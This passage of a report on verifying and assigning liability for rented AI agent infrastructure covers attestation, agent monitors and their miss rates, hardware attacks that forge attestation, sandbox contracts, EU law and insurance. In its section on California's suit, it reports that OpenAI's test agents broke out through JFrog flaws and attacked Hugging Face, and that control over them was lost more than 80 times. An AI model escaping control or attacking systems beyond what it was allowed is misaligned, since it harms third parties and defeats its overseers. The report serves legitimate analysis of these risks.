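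Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services run on. Volunteers do most of the checking, and four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a flaw in the encryption offered by the reseller Venice. The flaw let Venice's server substitute its own key for the one that protects the model's answers, then read those answers.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes an attested system for agents. The system fixes the list of permitted tool calls before the agent reads any outside text, and an attested monitor blocks all other calls. In tests with simulated tools, the monitor stopped every unauthorised call. When it used a language model to judge whether disclosures broke privacy rules, it missed 18% of violations by one of the three agents tested. The monitor's record can prove that an agent followed its plan, but not that the plan was sensible.

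The hardware normally measures software only at startup. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that keeps checking agents as they run. The system detects a change in about half the interval between checks, or about five seconds if it checks every ten seconds. It slowed the work by less than 5% in 14 of 16 configurations.

Getting a report takes seconds. In *EnclaveX* (2026), the whole exchange took about 1.2 seconds. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) measured 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, though a service can reuse most of these results.

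Running a model on protected hardware can slow it down. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that two models produced 17.7% and 21.1% less text per second. On NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured a loss of 1% to 3% with careful configuration, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so ordinary customers may find the smaller loss hard to match.

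Jin and colleagues' agent responded about a third more slowly in protected hardware and needed a larger machine, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of about a cent. At 167 hours a month, the invoice firm would pay $32 instead of $2. The firm could afford this, but its programmer would have to learn which measurements to expect and update the expected values with every release.

### Physical attacks on protected hardware

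Attestation fails if someone steals the signing key. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, an attack that reads a server's memory traffic with a device costing under $1,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain that they extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines. With those keys, they could forge attestation reports for software running without protection and pass NVIDIA's check. They also broke AMD's protection. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a later attack that also needs a device attached to the server's memory.

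Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside the scope of what their products protect against, and Intel has indicated that no update can fix the encryption in its current processors. Some services now verify that a server is in a known data centre, which helps, but customers then have to trust whoever guards the building. This is a small concern if a large cloud company owns the server, but a serious one if the owner is an unknown host, because the customer wanted to avoid relying on that host's word.

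### Open code, the customer's own cloud and audit rights

E2B doesn't list remote attestation among its security controls, so the invoice firm would need other evidence. E2B publishes its runtime, the software that runs the sandboxes, as open source. A specialist can read it, install a copy and attack that copy without endangering other customers. The firm could also run its network tests on both the copy and the hosted service and investigate any difference, but matching results wouldn't prove that the hosted service runs the published code.

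Enterprise customers can have E2B run its sandboxes in their own AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure account. They can then see the host machines and collect network records from the cloud company instead of relying on E2B's logs. But E2B still sets up and operates the system, so customers have to trust its staff and software. The cloud company's records also may not show each microVM, so they might not be enough to confirm that a particular sandbox has been deleted.

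A firm that runs everything itself no longer depends on these providers' promises, but it has to do their work. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for running a model costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks most teams should self-host only for their most sensitive work.

Audit rights are contract terms that let a customer, or an auditor it hires, examine a provider's records and sometimes its premises. Audits can check things that no technical test can, such as whether staff deleted a former customer's data. EU data protection law requires these rights when a company processes personal data on a customer's behalf, and EU rules for financial firms require broader inspection rights for critical services.

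| Method | Claim it can check | Cost | What the customer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Which software started, on which hardware | Slower models, by 1% to 40%; expertise to check reports | The chip maker, whoever guards the server, and the quality of the software |
| Open-source runtime | How the isolation works, and whether a copy withstands attack | A specialist's time | That the provider runs the same code with safe settings |
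| Provider's software in the customer's cloud account | Which host machines exist and where data goes | An Enterprise contract; staff to manage the account | The provider's operators and software, and the cloud company |
| Audit rights | Whether staff followed procedures, such as deleting data | An auditor's fees and the provider's cooperation | The provider's records, and its conduct between audits |

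The invoice firm can afford the test plan, which needs a few days of programming and a cheap server. It should also ask for the penetration test report that E2B offers alongside its SOC 2 report. Instead of full audit rights, the firm could ask for a contractual right to a written answer within two days if one of its decoys is triggered.

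## Who is liable when a provider's layer fails?

A provider can explain in writing to the invoice firm what went wrong, but the explanation doesn't repay a loss. Under current contracts, when a rented layer fails, usually the provider repairs it and the developer answers to the people it harmed and bears the cost.

Suppose a fault in E2B's isolation lets another customer's program change files in the invoice firm's sandboxes. For two weeks, the program replaces suppliers' bank account numbers in the results of the agent's code. The firm hasn't yet written the code that checks account numbers against its own records, so the agent drafts payments to a criminal and an employee releases them. The firm loses $500,000: $420,000 in payments, $50,000 in profit because unpaid suppliers stop delivering, and $30,000 on an investigation.

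E2B has to repair its sandbox. The suppliers never received their money, so the firm normally still owes them $420,000. US courts sometimes put such a loss on whichever side could more easily have prevented the fraud. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a buyer paid a criminal who had broken into the seller's email, and an appeals court ordered a trial to decide which company had been careless. The suppliers here weren't careless, so the firm has to pay twice and then try to recover what it can from its providers.

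### What the contracts promise

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies the model and its output "as is". Customers must judge whether the output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon's cloud have the same duty, because AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* contains the same clause.

E2B's *Terms of Service* (2024) offer the service "as is". Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026) does warrant that the service will work, in all material respects, as its documentation describes. If it doesn't, the customer's only remedy is prompt correction, with no compensation. AWS's customer agreement (2026) promises reasonable measures to help customers secure their data, and makes customers responsible for configuring AWS services properly.

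An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs when an outsider makes a claim against that party. Providers give narrow indemnities but often ask for broad ones.

| | Anthropic | E2B | Modal | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on what it owes | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the service at fault | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the service at fault |
| Outsiders' claims it covers for the customer | Intellectual property | None | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
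| Outsiders' claims the customer covers for it | The customer's inputs; prohibited uses | Any use of the service, unless E2B's negligence is the only cause | Infringement or illegality involving the customer's data | Any use of the service |
| Notice of incidents | In a separate data addendum | No deadline | 48 hours, for personal data only | In a separate data addendum |

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) likewise extend its indemnity to claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. None of these promises would help if a supplier sued the firm over a misdirected payment. If the supplier sued E2B instead, the firm might have to cover E2B's costs, because the firm's missing account check was also a cause. Runtime, a company that runs agents for its customers, explicitly requires them to cover claims arising from "actions taken by your agents through systems you connect".

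Modal's 48-hour notice would matter a great deal in a two-week fraud, but whether it applies depends on what the attacker accessed or changed. Modal's definition of a data breach includes unauthorised alteration, so a changed invoice that named a supplier's bookkeeper might qualify, while a changed file containing only a company's account number might not.

Service credits compensate for downtime, so a firm would get nothing if a sandbox leaked but stayed available. AWS has let customers request a credit equal to what they paid for a service while it was unavailable. For a service that costs $150 a month, a credit for all fourteen and a half hours of trouble in October 2025 would be about $3.

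E2B's terms also forbid customers to "probe, monitor, scan or test the vulnerability" of any part of its service. E2B probably didn't mean to stop a firm from checking whether its own network rules work, but the wording is broad enough that the firm should ask for written permission first. Otherwise, the tests could give E2B a reason to close the firm's account.

### How much of the $500,000 comes back?

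At E2B's minimum of $150 a month, the firm has paid $1,800 in the past year, so E2B owes it at most that amount, or 0.36% of the loss. If the fault had happened after the firm's first monthly payment, the limit would be $150, which is less than the $1,000 that a customer who has paid nothing can claim.

The limit would be even lower at Modal, where 2,000 five-minute sessions a month would cost about $29 a year at the prices LogRocket calculated. Providers of cheap sandboxes accept almost no liability, and few customers notice this when they compare prices.

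The firm would also have trouble recovering from anyone else.

| Who claims from whom | Basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier from the firm | Unpaid invoice | None |
| Firm from E2B | Contract | The $1,800 limit; E2B also excludes lost profits |
| Firm from Anthropic | Contract | The model didn't cause the fault |
| Firm from the cloud company beneath E2B | Negligence | No contract, and the loss is purely financial |
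| Firm from the criminal | Fraud | Finding the criminal and the money |

US courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence when the parties have no contract. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses that lost income when a huge gas leak emptied the surrounding neighbourhood.

Courts don't always enforce a contract's limit on liability. California's Supreme Court ruled in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract can't limit damages for deliberate injury. A customer may also be able to recover more than the limit by proving gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. Delta Air Lines is making this argument against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update in July 2024 crashed computers around the world. Delta put its losses at $500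 million, while CrowdStrike said their contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta's gross negligence claim to proceed.

Delta can afford years of litigation. The invoice firm would have to prove extreme carelessness in private arbitration, without access to E2B's machines. E2B's terms also bar it from joining other customers in a class action.

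Contracts can protect customers more than this. In a May 2025 agreement, since replaced, OpenAI accepted liability for indirect losses if it breached its security commitments, and removed its overall liability cap for gross negligence. Its liability for an ordinary security failure was still capped at a year's fees.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Companies that use AI have tried to avoid liability for it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website ruled out applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused the refund.

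In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but the tribunal said a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot.

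The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It also did not consider whether a software supplier should share the cost. But its reasoning would apply equally to a rented chatbot, since the customer dealt with the airline and had no way to know who had built the software. Similarly, the invoice firm's suppliers deal with the firm and have never heard of E2B.

### What three EU laws change

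Article 25(4) of the **AI Act** requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool, service or component. "Provider" here means the company that puts the AI system on the market, usually the agent's developer. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

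This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Checking invoices is not on the list. If the firm turned its agent into a tool that decides which individuals can get credit, E2B and Anthropic would each need such an agreement with it. The agreements would give the firm a legal basis for asking how the sandbox works, but Article 25 doesn't set liability limits or require anyone to pay compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

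**The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)** has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other EU financial firms since 17 January 2025. A financial firm stays fully responsible for its legal duties when it rents technology. Its contracts must oblige technology providers to help with incidents, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. For critical or important functions, providers must also allow inspections and report problems that could affect the service.

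DORA also gives EU authorities direct oversight of the technology providers that the financial system depends on most. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but no specialist in AI models or sandboxes. If a listed company withholds information or refuses an inspection, the authorities can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover every day for up to six months. They can only recommend that it fix a weakness, but if it ignores the recommendation, national regulators can make financial firms stop using its services.

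The invoice firm isn't a financial company, but if it sold its agent to a bank, the bank would ask it for the contract terms that DORA requires. The firm would then need similar promises from E2B, whose standard terms don't include them.

**The new Product Liability Directive** is the only one of these laws that gives injured people a claim for compensation. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and it covers digital services that a product needs to work. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, only that a defect caused the damage, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If both the finished product and a component are defective, the person can claim the full amount from either maker.

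Companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person. They also can't reduce it by pointing out that a hacker exploited the defect.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. It doesn't cover property used only for work, data used for professional purposes, purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. The firm can't claim its $500,000 under the directive, both because it is a company and because its loss is purely financial.

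The result would be different for a household agent that organises family photographs in a rented sandbox. If a sandbox fault destroyed the photographs, their owner could sue the agent's maker, and perhaps the sandbox company if a court accepted the sandbox as a component. The maker could then try to recover what it paid the owner from the sandbox company, but that claim would be subject to the ordinary contract between the two companies.

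### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. It accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance (conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights). It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

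OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, since three other companies' models also broke into real systems during tests. But it is a weak argument that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen the danger, because if every lab knew about it, OpenAI could foresee it too.

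California's public nuisance theory also has problems, because judges disagree about how far to extend a doctrine developed for blocked roads and polluted rivers. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance award against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021. California's courts have been more receptive. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable because they had promoted it for homes while knowing that it was harmful. California will probably have to show that OpenAI had similar knowledge, and the state's best evidence is the warnings that staff saw in the weeks before the attack.

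No court has yet ruled on the claims. If the state wins, OpenAI could have to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits, but Hugging Face wouldn't be compensated. The state sued OpenAI, which chose to run the tests and could have stopped them. It did not name JFrog as a defendant, although JFrog's software had the flaws that let the agents out.

Other companies may divide responsibility in the same way. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, who attributed the agents' use of Modal sandboxes in the same attack to a customer's mistake rather than a failure of Modal's isolation. A provider whose layer worked has a good defence. The invoice firm has a weaker one, because prompt injection is so well known that the firm could hardly call the resulting loss unforeseeable.

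Florida is testing broader theories of liability in its June 2026 suit over ChatGPT. The claims include negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

### What insurers exclude

The firm's insurance may not cover the losses its providers won't. A standard general liability policy covers injuries and damaged property, so it wouldn't cover a misdirected payment, whether or not AI was involved. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses for these policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Each insurer decides whether to add such clauses, so two firms with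 otherwise similar policies may have very different cover.

The firm's best hope of recovering the money is a crime or cyber policy that covers fraudulent transfers. Such policies often pay much less for this kind of fraud than for other losses, and some pay only if an employee phoned the supplier to confirm the new account. If the insurer paid a $250,000 limit and E2B paid $1,800, the firm would still lose $248,200. If nobody made the phone call, it might lose nearly all the money. The firm should also ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers a payment that an AI agent drafted.

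Insurers have good reason to be nervous because a fault at a large sandbox company could produce thousands of claims in the same week, whereas a burglary affects one customer. An insurer that pays a claim can normally take over the customer's right to sue the provider, but the same $1,800 limit applies. Some specialist insurers do sell cover for AI failures, and they can at least charge less to firms that test their agents.

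### Does liability reach whoever could have prevented the loss?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. Only E2B, perhaps with its cloud provider, could have prevented the isolation fault, yet E2B owes almost nothing.

Suppose a fault in a provider's layer has a 1% chance of occurring in a year and would cost 1,000 customers $500,000 each. The expected loss is $5 million a year, but if the provider's liability is limited to $1,800 per customer, its expected liability is only $18,000. Preventing the fault for $1 million a year would reduce total expected costs by $4 million, but the provider's liability alone gives it no reason to do so.

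Providers have reasons besides liability to take care, since a sandbox company known for leaking would soon have few customers. Vercel offered up to $1 million to people who attacked its sandbox, without a customer's contract claim forcing it to. But the risk to their reputation motivates providers only if customers find out about a fault, and most of these contracts don't require providers to disclose one that affects only business data.

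There are good reasons to limit a provider's liability. If 1,000 customers each lost $500,000, the total of $500 million would bankrupt most start-ups, so unlimited liability would not guarantee that customers recovered all their losses. A provider also can't tell whether a $150 customer is running a chess tutor or an agent that pays suppliers. If it had to insure both, the chess tutor's operator would be charged for the payment agent's risks. And the invoice firm could have stopped this fraud with a few lines of code that compared each account number with the firm's own records.

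The firm should bear much of this loss, but not 99.6% of it. A fairer contract would keep the usual limit on the provider's liability for ordinary faults and set a much higher one for failures of isolation, which customers can't prevent or test for. Large companies negotiate terms like these, but a customer paying $150 a month can't. It can still ask its bank to cap payments to any account it hasn't paid before. With a cap of $5,000 a day, this two-week fraud would have taken $50,000 over ten working days instead of $420,000.
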